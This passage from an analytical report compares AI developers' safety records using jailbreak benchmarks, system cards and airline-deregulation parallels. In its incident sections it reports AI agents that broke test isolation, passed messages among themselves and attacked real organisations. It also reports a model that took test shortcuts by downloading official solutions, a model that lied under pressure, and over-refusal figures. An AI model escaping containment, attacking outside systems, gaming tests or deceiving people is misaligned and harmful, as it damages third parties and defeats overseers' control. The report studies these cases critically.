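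The gap reverses in one test, *ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which assessed nine models for use in education. Its safety standards include content considered sensitive in Chinese schools. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 89.7 on safety and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 89.5, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.5, GPT-5.4 76.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 70.2. The three American models declined 40% to 50% of the requests they were supposed to refuse. Three of the four general-purpose Chinese models declined at least 94.7%, and the fourth, ByteDance's Doubao, declined 61.1%.

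Much of this lead comes from rules specific to China. The difference in refusals between the two groups was 28.9 points larger for requests that violate regional norms than for requests that would be harmful anywhere. The Chinese models still refused more of the universally harmful requests, which is the part of the result relevant to a safety gap.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from a Beijing institute, is less favourable to Chinese developers. It tested 22 models with and without five kinds of jailbreak, and placed Anthropic's Claude models first, with the DeepSeek and GPT models level with them or close behind. Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama models were less consistent under attack, and the Llama models' failure rate on basic content safety rose at least several-fold. The institute has no obvious reason to favour an American company, so its ranking is good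 evidence for Anthropic's lead, but it does not support a wide gap between DeepSeek and OpenAI.

### Why the tests disagree

The results differ partly because the tests count attacks differently. CAISI tested Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 alongside GLM-5.2 and found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than the other Chinese models. Yet K2.6 and V4-Pro were among the models that seemed unharmed by jailbreaks in Maple and colleagues' benchmark. CAISI's cyber test uses the jailbreak that works best against each model, whereas Maple and colleagues average over 11 attacks.

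A model can look much safer when results are averaged across jailbreaks than when it is judged by the most effective one. Suppose a model fully resists 29 of 30 jailbreaks, but the last one gets a harmful answer 90% of the time. Its average rate of harmful compliance is 3%, but its rate under the best attack is 90%. Attackers will use whatever works, so the second number is closer to the real risk. Such uneven resistance is common. Deniz and colleagues found that within a jailbreak test, a model's scores for its best and worst categories differed by 47 points on average.

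Graders also make errors. When Maple and colleagues checked their grader against human judgments, it rated 16.4% of harmful answers as safe and 37.9% of safe answers as harmful. At those error rates, it would flag about 38% of a perfectly safe model's answers, yet in the benchmark it flagged only 18.7% of answers under attack. It must therefore have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe answers in the benchmark than in the check, by an unknown amount. Grading errors could easily account for gpt-oss's 3.3-point rise.

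Deniz and colleagues used gpt-oss-120B as their general-purpose grader even though it was also one of the models under test. They regraded everything with a Google model, and the two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated (0.985), so grader bias is unlikely to explain gpt-oss's high score.

A model's age matters at least as much as which company made it. In the same tests, jailbreak resistance rose from 70.5 for Claude 3.5 to 98.5 for Claude 4.5, from 51.4 for GPT-4o to 90.2 for GPT-5, and from 47.4 for xAI's Grok 3 to 78.1 for Grok 4.1. These gains of 28 to 39 points are as large as most gaps between companies, so comparing one company's old model with another's new one can create or hide a safety gap.

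This probably explains some of the conflicting results for DeepSeek. Its bad results come from R1 and the R1-0528 update, both released in the first half of 2025, and its better ones from V3.2 and V4. DeepSeek may have improved, but the tests of the later models were also different. Any improvement was uneven, since Tong and colleagues found that V3.2-Speciale, a variant tuned for long reasoning, was less safe than the ordinary V3.2 on several measures.

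Model size may also matter. In the benchmark by Maple and colleagues, the three smallest models had an average gap of about 21 points, compared with 7.6 overall. Three models are too few to establish a rule, and Deniz and colleagues gave the small Qwen3.5-9B a jailbreak score of 98.8.

A model can also behave differently in different languages. When CAISI asked Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking about politically sensitive subjects, its answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. This test measured censorship, and refusals of dangerous requests may not follow the same pattern. Still, the result suggests that a score from an English-only test may not hold in Chinese. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Chinese and American developers concentrate their safety work on different content, which would give each group an advantage on tests written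 in its own country.

Filters outside the model can raise a closed model's score. Deniz and colleagues left such filters on when they tested closed models through their makers' services, and ran open models on local computers. Filters may therefore have raised Claude's score of 98.5, while Qwen's 99.5 came from the model itself, which if anything makes Qwen's result more impressive.

A model can score perfectly on tests of harmful requests by refusing everything. Among the models Deniz and colleagues tested, those that resisted jailbreaks better tended to refuse more harmless requests (a correlation of -0.39 between the two scores). Claude 3.5 refused about one harmless request in three. Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern in education, where the models with the highest safety scores tended to be the worst at practical teaching.

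A low jailbreak score might therefore reflect a deliberate choice to be more helpful. This is a reasonable defence for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which both score above 90 on harmless requests. It is a weaker defence for xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4 and GPT-5 came out about a month apart and handle harmless requests almost equally well, at 88.3 and 87.9, but GPT-5 scores 17 points higher on resisting jailbreaks. xAI could evidently have made Grok 4 safer without making it much less helpful.

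### Newness, country or open release?

Models with open weights are not necessarily easier to jailbreak than closed ones. In the tests by Deniz and colleagues, OpenAI's open gpt-oss scores 91.9, slightly above the company's closed GPT-5, and Google's open Gemma 4 31B scores slightly above its closed Gemini 3. Open models appear at both the top and the bottom of the table, so a developer that publishes weights can still train a model to refuse firmly, even if others can later undo that training.

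A developer's country doesn't explain the results much better. On the same jailbreak measure, Chinese models range from 51.8 to 99.5 and American ones from 47.4 to 98.5. The same American agency tested two Chinese models against hijacking and found that GLM-5.2 did well and R1-0528 did badly, though it used different versions of its tests. National rules do seem to affect which subjects a model avoids, as the regional content in Jiang and colleagues' tests shows.

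xAI is the most useful check on newness, because it is an American company and the Grok models in these tests were closed. Neither country nor open release can account for Grok 4's jailbreak score of 73.2, which is well below those of Claude 4.5 and GPT-5. Newness might, but Gemini 3 scores 70.3, and Google DeepMind is the oldest of the established developers. On safety alignment, Grok 4 equals Claude 4.5. xAI therefore lags two of the three established developers on one kind of safeguard, which is a narrower failing than its F in the AI Safety Index would suggest.

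Mistral has the lowest score in that index, but none of its models appears in the top 20 of Deniz and colleagues or among those that Maple and colleagues or Jiang and colleagues tested. It is therefore unclear whether its low score corresponds to weak safeguards in its products.

Newer developers also differ a good deal in how closely they examine their own models. CAISI notes that Z.ai reported no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on safeguards or hijacking. By contrast, *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, spends about ten pages on the safety of its six open models, both in conversation and as agents. (They are unrelated to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.)

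The K2 Team also checked whether its largest model had cheated on a test of computer tasks. It found that 24 of 500 apparent successes, or 4.8%, relied on shortcuts such as downloading the official solution. A developer's tests of its own models are weaker evidence of safety than outside tests, and a university has less to lose than a company from publishing embarrassing results. But being new to the field evidently did not stop the K2 Team from looking for problems and reporting them.

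## What happened when newer developers released capable models

A company's release history shows what it published about a model's safety, when it did so, and what it had to fix afterwards.

### Grok 4 and its late system card

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a page in Microsoft's catalogue of AI models for business customers. xAI did not publish a system card with it. Willison (2025), a software developer who reviews new models, pointed this out within days. There was still no card on 17 July, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, and xAI did not answer her questions about whether one existed.

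At the Seoul summit in May 2024, xAI and other developers promised to be open about what their models can do and how they assess the risks. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, told critics that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI may therefore have tested the model but failed to disclose the results at launch.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release. That is the date of its last update, so a first version may have appeared a little earlier. The card is fairly substantial. xAI gave the model thousands of harmful requests in six languages, with and without jailbreaks, and reports that it answered no more than 1% of them. xAI also removed the safeguards to test for dangerous knowledge. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Grok 4 scored at least 60%, compared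 with 22.1% for human experts. xAI did not test nuclear or radiological knowledge, arguing that governments already restrict the information and materials.

However, the card describes Grok 4 as it was in August. It lists filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, and a system prompt (instructions the model receives with every conversation) that tells the model what to refuse. It doesn't give the dates xAI introduced them, so it is unclear whether Grok 4 had the same protections in its first weeks.

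xAI credits the system prompt with much of the low answer rate. Microsoft's own evaluations found Grok 4 less aligned than the other models it had evaluated and offered in the same part of its catalogue, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. Microsoft may have tested the model without xAI's prompt, or its tests may have been harder.

Relying on prompts had already caused trouble that month. Around the time of the launch, an earlier version of Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised, and a statement on Grok's account attributed the behaviour to instructions that included telling the model not to be afraid to offend people. According to Willison, the system prompts xAI had published did not include these instructions. He also relayed another developer's objection that changing the prompt could not have made other companies' models behave so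 extremely.

xAI's next releases came with cards, but the contents were not always reassuring. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), for a programming model, is dated 26 August, about a week after xAI published a new safety framework. The framework set a limit of 50% on a test of how often a model lies under pressure. Grok 4 had scored 43%, but the new model scored 71.9%, as the critical essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out. xAI released it anyway, arguing that few people would use a coding model as a general assistant and that it had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4. That argument may be right, but a limit that a company can explain away within a week offers little protection. The public knows about the breach only because xAI published the score.

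In September, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) stated that the company had tested safety-relevant behaviour before release. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, reused the refusal test from Grok 4 and reported that the model answered 5% to 7% of plain harmful requests, up from roughly zero. By April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) was dated 12 August, and the company revised it five days later to correct results, including those on self-harm and honesty. xAI thus publishes cards more regularly than it did, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found large gaps in its testing, including no data on whether its models could speed up AI research. The institute also found no procedure linking a crossed threshold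 to a release decision.

The most visible harm from Grok had little to do with such thresholds. In January 2026 people used it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X, the social network that hosts Grok, and X restricted the image tools.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral 7B

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026 as a service and as open weights. The model card (DeepSeek, 2026) covers the model's architecture, licence, intended uses and training data. It describes precautions for privacy and intellectual property, such as screening personal information out of the training data, but reports no tests for dangerous capabilities and no safeguards against misuse. DeepSeek's terms of service apply to people who use the model through its API, but the weights come under the MIT licence, which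 permits almost any use.

The much longer technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has sections on Chinese writing, search and office work but none on safety. DeepSeek evidently trained the V4 models to refuse some requests, since Jiang and colleagues gave the smaller V4-Flash a high safety score in their education tests. Like xAI with Grok 4, DeepSeek may have done more safety work than it published. But xAI eventually reported its results and could add filters to its service after launch, which DeepSeek cannot do for downloaded copies.

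DeepSeek updated V4 Pro in August. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, found no obvious announcement page for the new version. It was first available only through the programming interface, and DeepSeek later released the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

Mistral took a similar approach with its first model, Mistral 7B. It published the weights in September 2023, the year of its founding, and acknowledged in the launch post that the version tuned to follow instructions had no moderation mechanism. The model was too small to worry many people, but V4 Pro has more than 200 times as many parameters, so the same omission matters more. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute urged Mistral to publish a safety framework and improve its weak results on safety benchmarks.

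### What OpenAI required for similar capability

CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in the month it was released and found that it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. The precautions OpenAI took with GPT-5 are therefore a rough standard for judging DeepSeek's.

OpenAI published its *GPT-5 System Card* on 7 August 2025. The company decided to treat the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could do this and described the decision as precautionary.

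The decision triggered several layers of protection. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with weaponisation and to avoid giving detailed, usable instructions for research that could serve either medicine or weapons. A fast classifier checked all traffic to the reasoning models and passed any conversation about biology to a second model, which judged whether the answer was safe to show the user. OpenAI could also ban users and, in extreme cases, report them to the police. It added security controls against theft of the version without refusal training and set up a procedure for fixing weaknesses discovered after launch.

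The card also allows a direct comparison with Grok 4, because SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had tested both models.

| SecureBio test | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, text questions only | 46.0% | 45.8% | Not given |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 51.4% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 51.7% | 32.4% |
| World-class biology | 47.6% | 37.4% | Not given |

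Grok 4 roughly equalled GPT-5 on the first two tests, did slightly better on the third and scored about 10 points lower on the fourth. The models were therefore close enough on biology for a fair comparison of precautions. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as though it had crossed a threshold. xAI judged that its models posed a generally low risk of enabling malicious use, partly because of existing controls on weapons proliferation, but it too had filters for biology and chemistry by 20 August.

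| | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published results on dangerous capabilities | At launch | In a card dated six weeks after launch | None in the model card |
| Outside testers named | SecureBio, Pattern Labs, METR, Apollo Research | None, though the card mentions third-party cyber tests | None |
| Screening for biological weapons | Two-stage checks on requests, tool use and answers | Filters on requests | None described, and impossible for DeepSeek on downloaded copies |
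| Action against dangerous users | Bans and reports to police | None described | Impossible on downloaded copies |

The safety gap between OpenAI and xAI is moderate and partly due to timing, while the gap between OpenAI and DeepSeek is wide. About eight and a half months after OpenAI released GPT-5 with these protections, anyone could download a model of similar overall ability that lacked them.

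### Why similar overall ability may not mean similar danger

CAISI's overall estimate gives each model one ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the predicted chance of success depends only on the difference between them. This is a sensible way to summarise many tests, but it can hide uneven skills, so this comparison doesn't show that DeepSeek released a model as dangerous in biology as GPT-5.

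V4 Pro's skills are uneven. It scored within 3 percentage points of GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, on CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks. On the cyber benchmark, it scored about 32%, estimated from a subset of the tasks, while GPT-5.5 scored 71%. The overall score gives equal weight to five fields (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), so strength in mathematics can offset weakness in cyberattacks.

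CAISI's published table has no column for GPT-5, so readers can't compare it with V4 Pro field by field. OpenAI judged that GPT-5 did not reach its High threshold in cyber, so a model that exactly matched GPT-5 there would not have needed extra protection under OpenAI's rules. The comparison therefore depends mainly on biology and chemistry, where CAISI tested general scientific knowledge but not help with weapons. V4 Pro scored 74% and 90% on those science tests, against 72% and 91% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out about two months earlier. V4 Pro's biological knowledge might therefore be ahead of GPT-5's as easily as behind it.

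DeepSeek's omission is serious because V4 Pro might have reached a level that another company had treated as dangerous, though nobody has shown that it did. A careful developer would want to settle that question before an irreversible release.

### How long before open models catch up?

DeepSeek estimates from standard reasoning benchmarks that V4 Pro trails the best models by three to six months, while CAISI estimates about eight months. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro looks about equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, but it does worse on several that DeepSeek left out. These include a private software engineering test that CAISI built and a partly private abstract reasoning test from the ARC Prize Foundation. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which makes its estimate more credible.

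UK AISI separately estimated that open models lag closed ones in cyber skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. After that lag, anyone determined to misuse a skill that a closed model's safeguards block could switch to a downloadable model of similar ability. UK AISI warns that open models with such skills create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

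Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to users in July 2026, 11 days before its own deadline for releasing the weights, which gave outsiders time to test the model before anyone could download it. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings about its weak safeguards against cyberattacks on 23 July, and Moonshot AI released the weights later that month. This order was better than DeepSeek's, which published V4 Pro's weights before CAISI reported on the model, but outside warnings only help if the developer is willing to act on them.

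K3 succeeded once in attacking the agencies' simulated company network, a real advance for an open model. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model at cyberattacks, reached only step 11 on average, six steps fewer than K3. The network has about 20 machines, and the agencies estimate that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. They conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company systems without help if someone directs it to and provides initial access. The simulated network is easier to attack than real ones because it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

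On the exploit-building benchmark, the leading American models averaged 76.2%, more than twice K3's score. The Decoder suggests that K3 does much better on general benchmarks because Moonshot AI may have trained it on answers from Anthropic's Fable model, as Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has alleged. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a model trained on Fable's answers would pick up little of that skill. The accusation is unproven and comes from an official of a rival government. If it is true, an established developer's safeguards also limited what a less careful company could copy.

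### The established developers' own record

xAI was not alone in publishing late. Nolan notes that Google and OpenAI had also released models before their system cards. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI took about as long to publish a card for its deep research tool that February. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a card and told the news site TechCrunch that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. Both companies had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on their most powerful new models, a pledge that xAI had not joined. xAI's delay was longer, and its model was arguably more worrying, but the lapses were of the same kind.

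Even OpenAI's thorough testing of GPT-5 came late for some risks. METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could act dangerously on their own, spent three weeks on the model and found no severe risk. But it pointed out that some of the risks it was studying arise when a company uses a model internally or when someone steals its weights. If METR had found such a risk, the best time to guard against it would already have passed. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute similarly advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before using a model widely inside the company.

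That same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their cyber skills. METR's later investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), found that the agents had broken in, although The Decoder had reported soon after the attack that Hugging Face fended it off with real effort. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

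Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

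These incidents are among the most serious on record, and they come from the two companies with the best grades in the AI Safety Index. They weaken the case that a high grade means a company has its systems under control. But they don't show that newer developers are safer, because the number of incidents recorded for a company depends on how capable its agents are, how much it uses them and what it discloses.

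A less capable agent that escaped onto a real network would be less likely to do serious damage. In the simulated attack, K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded six and seven times.

The public record of incidents depends partly on how much a company's agents are used and what the company discloses. Suppose company A runs its agents for a million hours, has four serious incidents and reports them all. Company B runs its agents for 50,000 hours, has one incident and never discovers it. The public record then shows four incidents for A and none for B, although B's agents have incidents five times as often per hour of use.

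Release histories have a similar limitation for comparing companies. Grok 4, V4 Pro and the late Google and OpenAI cards show that both newer and established developers have released capable models without publishing adequate safety information. But these cases are well known largely because something was missing, and prompt, complete cards attract less attention. Measuring how often each company falls short would require a list of all its major releases, with the dates it published each model and its safety results. Most newer developers have only a handful of such releases, so a single late card could change the rate considerably.

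## Why a newer firm may spend less on safety, and the record in other industries

There are so few releases to study that the argument that AI developers are less careful because they are new rests partly on economic reasoning. Airlines, trucking and banking offer a partial test of that reasoning, because many companies entered those industries or faced new competition in them while officials kept records of accidents and failures.

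### Incentives to spend less

Much safety work costs the same no matter how many customers a model has. Suppose testing a model for dangerous capabilities costs $20 million. A company that expects $10 billion in sales from the model would spend 0.2% of that on the tests, while one that expects $100 million would spend 20%. The smaller company would save a larger share of its expected sales by skipping the tests, even if the two models are equally dangerous.

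Limited money could explain why a small company runs fewer uplift trials, but not why it would delay or withhold results it already has, since publishing them costs almost nothing. If xAI had tested Grok 4 beforehand, as Dan Hendrycks said, money can't be the reason the results appeared six weeks after the launch.

A company's assets also limit what it can lose in court. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the judgment-proof problem, in which a company that could not pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. Suppose a $20 million safeguard removes a 1% chance of a disaster costing $10 billion. The safeguard prevents $100 million of harm on average, so a company rich enough to pay full damages would buy it. But it saves a company with only $500 million in assets just $5 million on average, less than its price, so that company does better to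 take the risk. If a disaster would cost more than any developer owns, all of them have too little reason to prevent it, though richer developers still have more to lose.

A company that pays for only part of the harm doesn't always release too early, because it also collects only part of the benefit. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a developer without competitors would choose the best release date for society if, in effect, it faced the same share of the possible harm as it collects of the benefits. If customers gain $4 for every $1 of the company's profit, the company collects 20% of the benefits and should face 20% of the harm. The company with $500 million in assets faces at most 5% of the harm from a $10 billion disaster, so it would be too willing to release.

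New companies often have less reputation to protect. Suppose skipping tests saves $20 million but brings a 10% chance of a scandal that destroys the business. A company whose future profits are worth $5 billion expects to lose $500 million by skipping them. One whose future profits are worth $100 million expects to lose only $10 million, so it skips them. The potential loss depends more on future profits than on current sales, so a young company with excellent prospects may have as much to lose as an old one.

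Even for established companies, the market penalty for an accident can be small. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reviews a study of 62 fatal passenger airline crashes. On the first trading day after a crash, the airline's stock market value fell by an average of 1.3%, or about $12 million in 1990 dollars. After deregulation, airlines that had a crash seem to have lost bookings equal to 10% to 15% of a month's traffic, mostly within two months, but this estimate is statistically weak. Passengers at least hear about plane crashes, whereas an AI company's customers may never learn that its model helped a criminal.

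Speed is valuable to a company trying to catch up. Choi and colleagues describe several advantages of early release. Users' prompts and corrections help a developer improve its model, a strong model helps programmers build the next one, and customers who have built a system into their work find it hard to switch. If a new model stays competitive for 20 weeks, spending three of them on tests uses up 15% of that time. However, a developer far behind has less reason to hurry. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models, so three more weeks of testing would have lengthened its lag by less than a tenth.

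A developer can also win users by publishing its model's weights. Other firms can then run the model on their own computers and programmers can build on it, so the developer needs less equipment and fewer salespeople. It gives up some sales, but a newcomer has few to give up. If publication cost a developer half its sales, a company selling $10 billion a year would lose $5 billion, while one selling $50 million would lose $25 million. A newcomer may therefore publish its weights for commercial reasons and thereby lose most of the safeguards it could have applied after release. OpenAI and Google also publish open models but keep their strongest models closed, which is consistent with this reasoning.

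A newer company can also argue that rivals' models already make the same harm possible. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, acknowledge that an expensive safeguard may not make the world much safer if a similar model is available with weaker safeguards. But they doubt that companies know enough about rivals' models and safeguards to rely on this argument, and they point out that some harms grow with the number of users, even if those harms were already possible. Suppose a chatbot seriously worsens the mental health of one user in a million. A rival with 100 million users harms 100 people, and a newcomer that attracts 50 million people new to chatbots harms 50 more.

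Established developers use this argument as well. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 considered risk relative to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. These included all three established developers but not xAI. By contrast, European transport regulators require a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones.

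### What safeguards cost

Williams and colleagues say that safeguards can be costly and time-consuming, but they give no figures. The clearest published figures are for running filters. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that their Constitutional Classifiers, an early set of filters against jailbreaks, added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model and led it to refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. In January 2026 the company reported a version that needed much less computing and refused 0.05% of ordinary requests.

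The cost of running safety filters grows with use. At an overhead of 23.7%, a company that spends $100 million on running its models would pay $23.7 million more, and one that spends $1 billion would pay $237 million more. Both pay the same proportion, whereas a fixed cost would take a larger share of the smaller company's budget. Developing the filters is a fixed cost, but companies that publish their methods reduce it for newcomers.

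Outside tests also take time. METR spent three weeks on GPT-5, though a company can prepare other parts of a launch while testers work.

Safeguards also make a model less useful if they block harmless requests, although GPT-5 resisted jailbreaks better than Grok 4 with hardly any such loss. Building precise safeguards may take practice. If so, a new developer would have to spend more than an established one for the same protection, or would get less protection for the same money. This safety gap could appear even at a company that cares a great deal about safety, because it would come from inexperience.

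### When safety helps a newcomer

Precautions can also bring in business. Williams and colleagues describe a "trust premium" that helps companies known for safety attract customers, partners and skilled staff. Such companies may also gain influence over new regulations and suffer less damage to their reputation after an incident.

Anthropic is the main example of a company that entered the market on a reputation for safety. Former OpenAI employees founded it, and it published its first safety framework in 2023, before OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs. It had many of a newcomer's incentives, including the need to catch up, so its record shows that a new company can choose to be careful and still reach the frontier.

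A dispute with the US Defense Department in early 2026 showed how Anthropic's reputation could both hurt and help it. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Over the next few days, Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts. A few days of downloads can't show whether new customers made up for the lost government business, and refusing certain uses is different from testing a model thoroughly. Anthropic had also just narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model, so its reputation evidently did not free it from competitive pressure.

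Other newcomers may find the same strategy less profitable. A reputation for safety attracts customers partly because rivals lack one, so the fifth company to claim it gains less than the first. Business customers also care most about harms that could affect them, such as agent hijacking, so their demand gives developers less reason to prevent models from helping people make weapons. CAISI's results only partly fit this pattern. GLM-5.2's safeguards were stronger against hijacking than on biology, but R1-0528 was weak against hijacking too.

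Insurers could charge careful companies less, which would reward precautions that customers overlook. Rose cites an estimate that a crash caused by pilot error raised an airline's liability insurance costs over the next five years by about 90% of one year's premium. Insurers can price airline risk because they have decades of claims to study, but they have no comparable record of AI disasters.

### Airlines after 1978

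The United States began deregulating air travel in 1978, letting airlines set fares and choose routes, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to regulate safety. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999) reports that the number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985. Many people feared that the newcomers would cut corners on safety.

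Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler tested this fear by comparing 20 established airlines with 25 new ones from 1982 to 1985. According to Savage, they examined maintenance spending, FAA inspections, near midair collisions and accidents, and could not establish that the new airlines were less safe. They even found weak evidence that new airlines spent relatively more on maintenance. Rose notes that accident rates varied enormously among the 25, which makes any difference between the two groups hard to detect. The grouping was also debatable, because Southwest counted as new even though it had flown within Texas for years.

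Another study in Rose's review covered 105 airlines from 1971 to 1987 and found that new airlines had less than half the accident rate of established ones, other things being equal. The study suggested that regulators may have watched newly certified airlines more closely.

Studies of fatal accidents found the opposite. Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins compared established airlines with 19 jet airlines that entered the market after deregulation, and Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn made a similar comparison. The table gives their results, as Rose reports them, and later figures from Savage and from *Aviation Safety* (1996), a report by GAO, the agency that audits the US government for Congress.

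| Study and period | Measure | New airlines | Established airlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Higgins, 1979–86 | A passenger's risk of death per flight | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 11.8 million |
| Oster and Zorn, 1979–85 | Fatal accidents per million departures | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| GAO, 1990–94 | Accidents per 100,000 departures | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| GAO, 1990–94 | Incidents per 100,000 departures | 8.1 | 5.4 |
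| Savage, 1991–95 | Accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures | 7.59 | 5.05 |
| Savage, 1991–95 | Pilot deviations per 100,000 departures | 1.48 | 2.46 |

Barnett and Higgins found that the risk of death was almost 14 times as high on new airlines, but only three of the 19 new airlines had a fatal accident, and each had one. If the three crashes were equally deadly and one had not happened, the risk would still have been about nine times as high. The result therefore doesn't depend on a single crash, but it is weak evidence about the other 16 airlines.

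Inexperience may explain part of the difference. Oster and Zorn attributed 0.60 accidents per million departures to pilot error at new airlines, compared with 0.16 at the largest established ones. Rose's own research found that airlines with more operating experience had fewer fatal accidents and fewer incidents, but experience had at most a weak effect on total accidents. This could explain why some studies found a gap in fatal accidents while others found no gap in total accidents.

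GAO defined an airline as new for its first five years. It found the largest gap in accident rates among airlines with large aircraft, where new airlines had 1.35 accidents per 100,000 departures and established ones had 0.30. But GAO's other figures imply that the new airlines' rate is based on only about four accidents. Among commuter airlines, which mostly flew smaller planes, the rates were almost equal, at 0.48 and 0.46.

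Incidents such as engine malfunctions are far more common than accidents, so they give a steadier measure of safety. Among new airlines with large aircraft, the incident rate more than tripled between the first and second years of operation. FAA officials suggested that fleets were growing faster than the airlines could train staff and maintain aircraft. If they are right, the danger comes more from growing quickly than from being new, and a young AI developer can add customers much faster than an airline can add planes.

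The FAA also took enforcement action against new airlines twice as often per departure as against established ones. This is weaker evidence of carelessness, because the agency inspected new airlines with large aircraft about three times as often, and more inspections uncover more violations.

A single airline, ValuJet, which had begun flying in 1993, dominated one of the best-known comparisons, an FAA analysis of low-cost airlines. The FAA completed the analysis on 2 May 1996, using data going back to 1990, according to Aviation Week's *Table Shows DOT Data Comparing Carriers' Safety Records*. It covered ten airlines, and ValuJet had the worst accident rate of the new ones, according to Aviation Week's *DOT Report Shows ValuJet Had Worst New-Entrant Accident Rate*. The FAA wrote that ValuJet "dominates the accident data", with five accidents, according to Government Executive's *In Wake of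 ValuJet Crash, More Turbulence* (1996). Nine days after the FAA completed the analysis, a ValuJet plane crashed near Miami, killing all 110 people on board.

Time's *Does Air Safety Have a Price?* reported that low-cost airlines other than Southwest had a far higher accident rate than the major airlines. Aviation Week's *Accident/incident data* showed that, with Southwest included and ValuJet excluded, low-cost airlines had almost the same accident rate as other jet airlines and a lower rate of serious accidents. The result therefore depends on which airlines are counted, much as the relation between AI developers' ages and their safety grades depends on whether Anthropic is included. Low-cost airlines were also not all new, since Southwest was 25 years old by then.

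Several other new airlines blamed ValuJet's crash for significant falls in their traffic over the next two months, according to FlightGlobal. When customers judge a whole group by its worst member, a careful newcomer benefits less from its own precautions but has a reason to want rules for everyone.

Established airlines did not visibly lower their standards to match the newcomers. Between 1970–78 and 1979–85, their accidents per departure fell by 54%, and accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71%, according to Oster and Zorn's figures. Skimping on maintenance should have caused more equipment failures. Savage later found that accident rates for large airlines had stopped improving around 1980, though he thinks a pause in technological progress is a more likely reason than deregulation.

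Accidents are linked more consistently to a firm's shortage of money than to its newness. Rose studied 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that when an airline's operating margin rose by 5 percentage points, its accident rate in the next year was about 5% lower and its fatal accident rate more than 15% lower. The effect seemed strongest at small and medium-sized airlines and may not exist at the largest. Savage cautions that three quarters of Rose's data come from before deregulation, when richer airlines may have been quicker to buy safer jets.

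### Trucking

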